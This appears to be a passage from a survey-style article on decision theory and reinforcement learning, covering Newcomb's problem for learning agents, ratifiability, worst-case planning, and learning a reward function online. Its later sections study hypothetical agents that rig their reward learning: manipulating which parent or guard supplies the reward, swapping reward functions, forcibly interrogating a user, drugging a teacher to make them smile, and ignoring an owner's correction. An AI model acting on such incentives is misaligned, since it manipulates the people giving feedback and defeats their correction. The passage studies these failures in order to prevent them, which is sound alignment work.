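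One reply in the discussion is that No-mega hardly matters because Omega is the one standing in front of you. But you learned that after the game began, and an updateless agent isn't supposed to change its policy in response to what it learns. A better reply, also from the discussion, is that a third being might just as easily reward the opposite behaviour, so the effects of imaginary beings like these roughly cancel out. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about what to expect before seeing anything, and the updateless case for paying depends on that judgement.

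Demski and Garrabrant argue that updateless decision theory makes sense only if your earlier self could foresee every situation you might face. Real agents think of new possibilities as they go along. Someone who had never imagined Omega has no earlier judgement about it to follow, and must work out afterwards what that judgement would have been.

Whether an agent decides in advance or after learning the facts is also separate from whether it reasons causally or evidentially. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a theory updateless if the agent selects a whole decision rule without taking its observation as given, and updateful otherwise. Causal, evidential and functional theories each have both versions. Rejecting updateless choice therefore doesn't commit anyone to a particular view of what an action brings about.

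### One toss and many rooms

A single turn of the button game closely resembles the mugging. Suppose an agent never pushes, except that it would push a button on turn 500. This exception raises the agent's reward by 2 if turn 500 has a button (a 25% chance) and lowers it by 2 if it doesn't (a 75% chance). On average the exception lowers the reward by 1, although an agent that finds a button on that turn would do better to push it.

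The analogy fails because the button game repeats. An agent that leaves every button soon enters rooms without one and collects +1 in each. After 100 rooms, it has more reward than an agent that always pushes, unless at least half the rooms had buttons, which is extremely unlikely. Someone who pays Omega after tails never receives anything in return. Repetition also lets a learning agent compare policies by trying them, while a person who meets Omega once has to decide from the argument alone.

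If Omega came back regularly, paying would be much easier to justify. The LessWrong Wiki reports Yudkowsky's argument that you should then pay to improve your chance of getting the $10,000 next time, and adds that causal decision theory also seems to support paying. That makes sense if paying now affects what Omega predicts later. In the button game, not pushing a button has this kind of benefit only for an agent that is still learning. A Q-learner that pushes and trains on the +1 becomes more likely to push again, which lowers its rewards in later rooms without buttons. An agent with a fixed rule for when to push loses nothing later by pushing.

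Whether to pay remains open to dispute even when always paying guarantees a gain. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 every time, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. But someone who would pay only on tails receives the full $10,000 after heads without paying anything. A person who has just seen heads can therefore argue that paying gains them nothing, because the prize depends on what they would have done after tails.

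## Newcomb's problem and learning when rewards depend on the policy

Newcomb's problem raises a similar dispute without a coin toss. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Beforehand, a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the player to take both. The player knows all of this.

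The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and reported that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which choice it is. The argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed, and together they hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability c whichever choice the player makes, one-boxers average $1,000,000 × c and two-boxers average $1,000,000 × (1 − c) + $1,000. One-boxers do better on average if c is above 50.05%.

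### The repeated game

Alexander and colleagues note that the original problem doesn't quite fit reinforcement learning, because it depends on what the player knows, and a learning agent only acts and trains. In their version, the agent plays the game repeatedly, sees the same observation every time, and has to learn any pattern from its rewards.

Before each turn, the environment runs a copy of the agent and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. After the turn, the copy trains on the agent's real action and reward, so its history is unaltered, unlike in the zeroed-reward environment. An agent that always takes one box earns 1,000,000 per turn, and an agent that always takes both earns 1,000.

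Alexander and colleagues report that standard learning agents quickly learn to take only the opaque box, though they give no figures and don't claim to settle the original problem. The result is surprising because the same kinds of agents learned to push the tempting button, and a theory of learning published in the same year seems to predict that they would take both boxes.

### Newcomblike decision processes

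The theory comes from Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. A **Newcomblike decision process** is like a Markov decision process, except that the next state and the reward can also depend on the agent's policy:

next state = T(s, a, π)

reward = R(s, a, s′, π)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and π gives the probability of each action in each state. Both T and R may involve chance. The environment can respond to the probability that the agent would take an action, whether or not the agent takes it this time.

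Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful style and an aggressive one, without other drivers knowing which. On careful days it has fewer accidents, which seems worth the longer journeys. But if many such cars drove carefully every day, other drivers would learn to cut them off. Journeys would then take much longer than on the careful days of the experiment, and some of the safety benefit would disappear.

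Newcomblike processes are narrower than extended environments. As Alexander and colleagues explain, the hypothetical situation can differ from the real one only in its latest observation. In Alexander and Pedersen's description, a Newcomblike process depends on the agent's current policy, while an extended environment can depend on how the agent would act after any training. The tempting button fits the narrower definition because the environment only has to determine what the current policy would do on seeing a button. The zeroed-reward environment doesn't fit, because it needs a copy of the agent that has trained on different rewards.

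### Why one-boxing is not ratifiable

Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p but not how the agent will choose this time, and fills the opaque box with probability p.

| Probability of taking one box | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 | 900,100 |
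| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |

In every row, taking both boxes pays 1,000 more than taking one. But the policy's average payoff is 1,000 + 999,000p, which rises with p up to p = 1.

A policy is **ratifiable** if it plays only actions that are best when the environment's response to that policy is held fixed. The term comes from a view in philosophy that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects look best given that decision. In Newcomb's problem, only p = 0 is ratifiable, and it has the lowest average reward of any policy. The best policy, p = 1, is not ratifiable because an agent following it could get 1,001,000 on any one turn by taking both boxes.

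A ratifiable policy can also do well. In Death in Damascus, another problem from philosophy, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he expects you to be in. If survival is worth 10 and Death knows your policy but not your coin tosses, always going to the same city earns 0 and choosing by a fair coin earns 5 on average. The coin toss is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Philosophers still disagree about whether rationality requires ratifiability.

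A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays a game against an opponent who uses the same policy, and both earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing a is ratifiable, but so is always choosing b, because b is the better reply to an opponent who always chooses b. Choosing a one-third of the time is also ratifiable, and earns 2/3 on average. In games like this one, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them, meaning neither player could gain by changing alone.

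### Where a learner can settle

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate how much each action is worth and use the estimates to choose. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate except on a small fraction ε of its steps, when it explores. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, with higher probabilities for higher estimates. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes it favor the highest estimate more strongly, and a learner that lowers the temperature over time is said to "cool".

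Their main theorem is that if the learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, at least in the states the learner keeps visiting. The theorem requires that the learner eventually choose the highest-valued action almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. The second requirement holds for Q-learning and two related methods if the learner never stops exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and small changes in policy cause only small changes in the environment's response.

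The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a learner settled on taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It would still occasionally take both boxes, and the opaque box would nearly always be full when it did. Its estimated reward for taking both boxes would approach 1,001,000, while its estimate for taking one box would approach 1,000,000. It would then prefer taking both boxes, so it could not have settled on one.

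A learner that stops exploring has more freedom. The theorem then requires only that all the actions it still takes be equally good given its policy, which is trivially true of any policy that always takes the same action. A learner that gave up trying both boxes early enough could therefore take one box forever. This weaker condition still excludes some optimal policies. In one example from Bell and colleagues, action 1 always pays 1 more than action 2, but both payoffs fall steeply as the learner moves away from an even mix:

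payoff of action 1 = 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²

payoff of action 2 = −100(p − 1/2)²

The best policy takes action 1 with probability p = 0.505. No value-based learner that meets the conditions can converge to this policy, because it would learn that action 1 gives more reward and take it more often.

### When a learner never settles

If the environment's response varies continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy always exists. Bell and colleagues derive this from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used in a standard proof that games have Nash equilibria. But a learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy chooses each city with equal probability, so an ε-greedy learner can't converge because it always favors one city.

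Softmax learners can mix evenly, but Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which they can't settle on a policy either. The problem's only ratifiable policy plays all three actions equally often. Near that policy, an action yields more reward the more often the learner plays it, so any slight preference grows. A learner that almost always plays one action also shifts away from it, because another action then yields more reward. The proof covers softmax learners whose temperature falls slowly to zero.

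Their experiments use two problems other than Newcomb's. The first is a version of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is again the only ratifiable one, goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They lowered the softmax temperature at step n as n^−α and ran at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 steps for each value of α they tested. They counted a trial as successful if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. A learner that always went to Aleppo would estimate 5, and one with the best policy would estimate about 6.67. The learner succeeded reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the curve of success rate against α bent sharply at α = 0.5.

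The second problem is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own probabilities, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An even mix is ratifiable but averages −3. Always playing rock would score 0, because every game would be a draw, but a learner that mostly plays rock finds that paper does better, and once it mostly plays paper, that scissors does. Bell and colleagues plot five runs of a softmax learner and five of an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01. The ε-greedy learners switched from one favorite move to the next in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that neither kind of learner ever settles on this problem.

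### Mostly one-boxing without settling on it

The main theorem applies only to policies that converge. Bell and colleagues' later theorems, about how often a learner takes each action, leave open the possibility that a value-based learner does not end up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" shows that if a learner with fading exploration keeps taking two actions a fixed share of the time each, always taking one must pay the same as always taking the other. Always taking one box pays 1,000,000 and always taking both pays 1,000, so the learner can't divide its turns between them in fixed shares. If the shares converge, the learner must make the same choice on nearly all of its turns. The paper's conditions allow that choice to be one box, since taking both boxes pays less once it becomes the learner's usual action.

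A hand calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an ε-greedy learner estimates the value of each action by the plain average of its past rewards, and currently prefers taking one box. Exploration has become rare, so the opaque box is almost always full. When the learner explores by taking both boxes, it usually gets 1,001,000, so its average for taking both eventually rises above 1,000,000 and it starts to prefer that action. The predictor responds by leaving the opaque box empty, the learner gets 1,000, and its average for taking both drops back below its average for taking one.

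For the average reward from taking both boxes to stay near 1,000,000, the learner needs about 999 exploratory rewards of 1,001,000 for each reward of 1,000 it gets when it prefers both boxes. So it takes both boxes only slightly more often than it explores, and the share of turns on which it does so falls to zero as exploration fades. The policy never converges, because the learner keeps switching its preference to both boxes for a turn, but it takes only the opaque box almost every time. A learner that starts out preferring both boxes can keep that preference, since it usually finds the opaque box empty when it tries taking only that one.

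### Does shared randomness explain the result?

A simpler explanation for what Alexander and colleagues observed is that their predictor uses more information than the agent's probabilities. Their agents were semi-deterministic and shared their random numbers with their copies, so the copy took the same action as the agent on every turn, even when the agent explored. The opaque box was therefore full exactly when the agent took one box.

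This removes the dependence on the policy. Taking one box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,000, whatever the agent usually does. Bell and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that the game is an ordinary Markov decision process if the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. Any competent learner should then take one box. They study the other version because they consider it more realistic for AI systems, which can act pseudo-randomly even when others can work out the probabilities of their actions from their source code.

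Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied reinforcement learning to Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They argued that a Newcomb-like problem is the better model of how machines interact with humans, and found that unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution that maximizes expected utility.

Shared randomness is therefore enough to explain the result. Whether it is necessary depends on the agent. Consider a Q-learner that picks one of the two actions at random on a tenth of its steps. If its copy tossed separate coins, the average payoffs would be:

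| Random numbers | Agent's preferred action | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Either | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Separate | One box | 950,000 | 951,000 |
| Separate | Both boxes | 50,000 | 51,000 |

With shared numbers, a Q-learner that starts by taking both boxes explores one box after about 20 steps on average. It finds 1,000,000 there and prefers one box from then on. With separate numbers, it finds the 1,000,000 only when it and its copy explore one box on the same step, which happens about once in 400 steps. If it ignores future rewards and has a learning rate of 0.1, one such find raises its estimate for one box by about 100,000, which is usually enough to make it prefer one box. The copy has the same table, so it now prefers one box too, and most later boxes are full.

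The Q-learner's estimate for taking both boxes will sometimes overtake its estimate for taking one, because the two are close and the rewards are noisy. When it does, the copy's preference changes too, the next opaque box is probably empty, and the estimate for taking both falls by about a tenth. The agent usually goes back to taking one box after a single turn. So it would mostly take one box even without shared randomness, although it would take longer to start doing so.

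Shared randomness matters much more for an agent that changes its probabilities gradually. If a softmax learner uses separate random numbers and cools slowly enough for its estimates to stay accurate, its estimate for taking both boxes is always 1,000 higher than its estimate for taking one. It therefore takes one box about 27% of the time at a temperature of 1,000 and less than 1% of the time at 200. With shared numbers, its estimate for one box would be 999,000 higher, and it would nearly always take one box.

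A2C and PPO, which adjust their probabilities directly, would ideally increase p, since the policy's average reward rises with it. But they compare the rewards of the actions they take under their current policy, and with separate random numbers, taking both boxes earns 1,000 more on average than taking one. Their updates would therefore lower p on average, though slowly, because a difference of 1,000 is hard to detect among rewards that vary by 1,000,000. With shared random numbers, taking one box earns 999,000 more. Running these agents with separately seeded copies would test this explanation, but the preprint reports no such run.

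### Planning for the worst case

An agent can avoid the difficulty by assigning values to whole policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the best of the policies they consider. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that also compares whole policies but plans for the worst case.

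An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about its environment a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold a set of hypotheses without saying how likely each one is. It works out how much a policy would earn under every hypothesis in the set, scores the policy by the lowest figure, and picks the policy with the highest score. Formally, each member of the set is a pair, (λμ, b), and the score of a policy is

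min over the set of (λ E_μ[f] + b)

where f is the total return, μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount. Both the set and its members can depend on the policy, so the agent can represent a predictor.

When a Bayesian agent sees that some course of events didn't happen, it drops that possibility from its calculations. The infra-Bayesian agent instead adds what it would have earned in that case to the amount b. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start, much as an updateless agent keeps counting the heads case after Omega's coin lands tails.

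For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or 0 in the opaque one. A predictor of accuracy α reads the agent's policy and predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The policy therefore earns on average

10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

This increases with p if α is above 0.55 and decreases if it is below. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 and always taking both earns 2. At 0.52, the two policies earn 5.2 and 5.8. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy on each side of the threshold. Aryal and colleagues report that it also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game, including mixed ones.

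These results show little about learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which they acknowledge left it nothing to learn. The agent also had only one hypothesis about the game, so there was no worst case to guard against. Any agent that put the same numbers into the formula above and picked the best p would do equally well. The experiment also can't support Aryal and colleagues' claim that their agent, unlike an evidential decision theorist, takes one box for the correct reason, because both take one box here.

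Worst-case planning does make a difference in their other tests, where the rewards don't depend on the policy. In one, the agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that put the risk at 1% had a median regret (expected shortfall from the best policy) of about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent that knew the true risk did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

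The program works only on problems with a finite number of outcomes, no changing state and a small set of hypotheses. It also searches a fixed list of candidate policies, which would grow quickly in a game with many situations. Aryal and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. In a harder version of their Newcomb test, the agent would not be given the predictor's accuracy and would have to learn from its rewards how the opaque box's contents depend on its policy.

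## Defining the reward by a fixed default policy instead of the agent's own

The copies and predictors in the earlier examples all use the agent's own policy, so the agent can change its reward by having a different policy. A designer can avoid this by choosing a **default policy** in advance and basing the reward on what would have happened if the agent had followed it. The idea comes from work on agents that learn their reward function while acting and may therefore be able to steer what they learn.

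Designers often find it hard to write a reward function that captures what they want, so they let the agent learn one from people's feedback. If people keep giving feedback while the agent works, they can close the loopholes it finds. But the feedback then determines which reward function the agent has to maximize, so the agent can gain by influencing the people who provide the feedback.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the problem with an envelope. Suppose we tell a new agent to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can find out what the reward is, but it can't change it. If we instead tell it to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write an easy one and put that in. We could also tell it to maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope in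 an hour if we had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put in its own message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

Formally, a learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after each complete history h. (Histories here contain only actions and observations.) The agent maximizes the reward it expects from whichever function it ends up with. The process is **riggable** if the agent's policy affects the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaging over the possibilities. It is **uninfluenceable** if the environment alone determines the probability of each reward function, so that the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

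P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The sum is over the possible environments μ. Any process that doesn't fit this formula is **influenceable**. The hour-old envelope and the one from the world without the agent are uninfluenceable, while the envelope the agent can fill is riggable.

### Asking a parent for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1, because banking is easier to do well in. Whether the child can influence the outcome depends on what it expects its parents to say.

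| What the child expects | Average from asking the mother | Average from asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

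In the second row, the child has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks, so it can't favor banking. But the parents may disagree, and then the child's career depends on which one it asked. The environment alone doesn't determine the right answer, so the process is influenceable.

An influenceable process can cause trouble even if it isn't riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it is much easier to lose on purpose than to win. In a comment on Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey compares an unriggable process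 to a medical treatment with no effect on average, and an uninfluenceable process to one with no effect on any individual.

Riggable processes can lead to stranger behavior. Suppose the child loses 1 unit of reward by asking the mother, whichever career it ends up with. Asking the father is better for both a banker (10 instead of 9) and a doctor (1 instead of 0). But the child still asks the mother, because it then gets 9 as a banker, whereas asking the father would get it only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a best policy for an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this. They also show that for every riggable process, some reassignment of its reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

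They also prove that, if we allow enough possible environments, every unriggable process has the same average reward functions as some uninfluenceable process, and so the same best policies. But the equivalent process may be hard to interpret. For example, one such process for the second row of the table assigns the environment in which both parents say "banker" a reward function of 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

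### The policy counterfactual

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, had already used a default policy to choose between two reward functions. Let X be an event that the agent can affect, and let π₀ be the default policy. For each possible initial state s of the world, the designer works out the probability that X would happen if the agent followed π₀ from there. The agent's history h is evidence about which initial state is the real one, so the probability that X would have happened is

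I(h) = Σ P(s | h) P(X | s, π₀)

The agent's reward is then

I(h) R₀ + (1 − I(h)) R₁

so R₀ counts to the extent that X would have happened under the default, and R₁ counts for the rest.

The agent can't rig this choice because its own policy doesn't appear in P(X | s, π₀) and it can't change the initial state. It can gather evidence about the initial state, which may move I(h) up or down, but no way of gathering evidence changes the expected value of I(h).

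Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the customers are adults, and a customer's appearance suggests the right age group two-thirds of the time. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one, or check the customer's ID, which reduces its reward by 1. If it doesn't check, there is a 1% chance that a human will check, correct any mistake and penalize the robot by 1. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

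With these rewards, the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband. It earns 0.99 per customer on average, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

The policy counterfactual replaces "the customer has a wristband" with "the customer would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". An ID check always reveals the customer's age, so I(h) is the probability that the customer is an adult, given what the robot has seen. The robot can't raise this probability by handing out a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults. Always checking ID would be a bad way to run the bar, averaging −1 per customer, but the robot never has to follow this default policy.

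The robot now also has a reason to find out how old people are. With the same numbers, it would check every customer's ID if the penalty for checking were less than 1/3. Under the original rewards it wouldn't check even with no penalty, because it could sell a drink to anyone with a wristband. The counterfactual removes its reason to hand out unearned wristbands, but at the actual penalty of 1 it still judges age by appearance, and a third of the people it serves are underage.

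Armstrong and colleagues extend the method to any learning process. For each environment μ, they work out which complete histories the default policy would produce and which reward functions the original process would assign to them:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

The sum is over complete histories h. Putting this into the earlier definition always gives an uninfluenceable process, however riggable the original was.

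### The gridworld experiments

They tested this on a version of the career example with twelve squares in a 4 × 3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Some money, worth 10 to a banker, is directly north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is directly south. The agent loses 0.1 every turn. It adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches. If it asks neither, its reward function is an even mix of the two.

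The default policy is to walk east three times, which takes the agent to its mother and then into a wall, ending the episode. The counterfactual agent's reward function is therefore whatever its mother would say. Armstrong and colleagues trained both kinds of agent by Q-learning, with 10% exploration and at most ten steps per episode, and repeated each setup 1,000 times. They scored the learned policies by the mother's answer:

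| What the parents will say | Standard agent | Its score | Counterfactual agent | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father and does as he says | 2.45 | Asks the mother and does as she says | 5.0 |
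| Both agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent wastes four turns asking a question whose answer it can already predict, because only asking makes it a banker. In the second, it can predict that either parent would tell it to be a doctor, so it avoids both. The even mix gives it 4.9 for taking the money, compared with 0.7 for asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope.

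The counterfactual agent asks only when it needs the answer. In the third case, it asks its mother even though its father is closer, because it can't learn anything about her answer from his. When the parents always agree, his answer is just as good, so it asks him instead.

These scores favor the counterfactual agent because the mother's answer defines both its reward and the correct reward. If the father's answer defined the correct reward in the third case, the same calculation would give the standard agent 5.2 and the counterfactual agent 2.25. The experiments show how the two agents behave differently, but they don't show that the mother was the right parent to ask.

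### If the agent's own policy replaces the default

With a fixed default policy, the reward depends only on the agent's history and the designer's model. Unlike the zeroed-reward environment, this environment never has to simulate the agent.

We can use Armstrong and colleagues' formula to work out what would happen if the agent's own policy replaced the default, though they don't do so themselves. In the one-question version of the career example, the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. If the agent's policy is to ask the mother with probability p, the formula gives the banker's reward function a weight of p and the doctor's a weight of 1 − p, whichever parent the agent actually asks.

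| Policy that defines the reward | Reward for asking the mother | Reward for asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| Default of asking the mother | 9 | 10 |
| Default of asking the father | 0 | 1 |
| Agent's own policy | 9p | 1 + 9p |

The reward for asking the father is 1 higher in every row, so the agent should ask him under either default. He may tell it to be a doctor, but under the first default it is still rewarded for being a banker, because the mother would have told it to be one.

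In the last row, the agent's average reward is 1 + 8p, which reaches its maximum of 9 if the agent always asks the mother. This is Newcomb's problem with smaller numbers, and asking the father is like taking both boxes. Always asking the father is the only ratifiable policy, but its average reward is only 1. An agent that compares whole policies will therefore ask the mother in order to become a banker, which is the manipulation that the default prevented. An agent that learns the value of single actions may not do this, just as the learning agents failed to leave the tempting button alone.

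### What a default policy requires

The designer has to choose a default that would reveal what people want. If the gridworld default had been to walk straight to the money, an agent following it would never have asked either parent. The reward function would have stayed an even mix, and the agent would have taken the money whatever its parents thought. "Do nothing" has the same weakness if people only give instructions when they have an agent to instruct. If they had never turned the agent on, they might not have written anything in the envelope.

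The agent also needs a model of what would have happened, and Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their definition depends on which model is used. Suppose a human will toss a coin to choose between two tasks. If the model treats the result as a hidden fact about the initial state, the agent can learn it by watching the coin land. If the model instead treats the result as decided by chance at the moment of the toss, every initial state gives each task a probability of one half, so I(h) stays at one half even if the agent follows the default exactly and sees the result. Both models predict the same observations, but the agent obeys the human's choice under the first and ignores it under the second.

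Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can learn to estimate the counterfactual if the process that produces the reward function is stable and works the same way in the real and counterfactual worlds. They warn that this can take a lot of computation. The estimate also becomes harder to check as the agent's actions take the real world further from the default, because the agent sees less of what the default would have produced.

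An agent may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the default. Suppose the default for a cleaning robot is to stand still. The robot starts using a solvent that makes its owner ill, and the owner changes the robot's reward function to penalize using solvents. If the robot had stood still, the owner would have had no reason to make this change, so the robot may disregard it.

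Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that their policy counterfactual doesn't help people who want X to control the agent in the real world, so they propose another method for that. In the concert example, the robot would get +1 for serving a drink to an adult and −1 for serving one to a minor, but only if a human had checked the customer's ID. The robot can't affect a customer's age or which customers the human checks, so it gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands. But when a human has added or removed a wristband, that is good evidence of the customer's age, so the robot acts on it at the bar.

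### Finding out by force, and other objections

Everitt and colleagues analyse the remaining incentives in a small grid where the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also walk onto tiles that change the reward function directly, so an ordinary agent gives itself reward for both rocks and diamonds and collects both. A counterfactual agent whose default policy is to visit the user and stay there can predict the correction, so it collects diamonds.

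They show that such an agent's only reason to influence its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This holds if the reward function doesn't directly affect the world, provides no information about how the world works, and gives rewards based only on the state of the world. But they add that the desire for information can also be harmful, since an agent might forcibly interrogate its user.

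Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Making it uninfluenceable means settling a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent plans as if its current learning process were permanent, so it has no reason to resist or encourage changes to it. If the search for information became a problem, the user could switch to a process that simply returned the current reward function.

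A riggable process can be hard to recognize from its description. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the 2020 paper, imagines an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Asking a guard at random and adopting the answer is uninfluenceable, though it may teach the AI the wrong thing. Working out which guard is honest and then adopting that guard's answer is riggable, even though it sounds more careful. If the AI expects the honest guard to say "cake" and finds death easier to deliver, it can stop investigating just before it is sure, or force the guard to change the answer. The post proposes using the answer the honest guard would have given if the AI had asked immediately.

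In a comment on the post, one critic argues that this line of mathematical work is most likely a dead end. Suppose the learning process always selects a reward function that measures how much the human teacher smiles. The agent can't change which function it gets, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The critic proposes adding constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

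The example shows that an uninfluenceable process can still reward manipulating people. The definition rules out only an incentive to manipulate which reward function is chosen, and the agent in the example has no such incentive. The problem is that its reward function rewards smiles however the agent gets them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, which leaves open how to specify a good reward function. A default policy can't supply one either if the process it relies on would have selected the reward for smiles anyway.

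## Whether such rewards teach an agent to reason about itself or to stop responding to reward

With a fixed default policy, an agent can predict its reward without knowing anything about its own policy. In extended environments its own policy matters, and Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent must be self-reflective to do well on average across them. By "self-reflective" they mean that the agent bases its actions partly on its own hypothetical behaviour, not only on its rewards and observations.

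They compare extended environments to a game with a box. The contents of the box change from one game to the next, and the rules depend on the contents. Players may look inside without penalty, so those who look have an advantage. In an extended environment, the agent takes the place of the box. Simulating the agent is how the environment looks inside, and an agent that examines itself can see what the simulation will show. To any other agent, the rewards would often seem random.

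The comparison is imperfect because the contents of the box change, so a player has to look every time. An agent brings the same policy to every environment, so its designer can look once and choose a policy that is easy to predict. A constant agent does the same thing in every history the environment could simulate, so it never has to examine itself. Players might also work out the rules from their results without opening the box, as the Q-learner did when it settled on action a under the zeroed-reward rule.

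### The universal self-reflection measure

To say exactly what "on average" means, Alexander and colleagues adapt Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. They define an agent's universal self-reflection intelligence as

Υ_ext(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all well-behaved, computable extended environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π collects in environment μ over an endless run. An environment is well-behaved if this total exists and lies between −1 and 1 for every computable agent. The zeroed-reward environment is well-behaved if we discount later rewards.

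K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. This program takes the history and the agent's program as inputs, and it must respond the same way to any two agent programs with the same policy. The measure therefore excludes the halved-learning-rate environment, because two agent programs with the same policy can behave differently with halved learning rates.

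The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one millionth. Legg and Hutter chose weights of this kind because, with equal weights, "no free lunch" theorems imply that no agent does better than any other on average. The programs must be in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The weights then add up to at most 1, so every agent's score lies between −1 and 1.

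Nobody can compute this score. To find an environment's complexity, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but no general method can tell whether each of those programs will ever finish. We would also have to decide which environments are well-behaved, which means considering every computable agent over an endless run. Shane Legg and Joel Veness have built a computable approximation of the original intelligence measure, and Alexander and colleagues say the same technique would work here.

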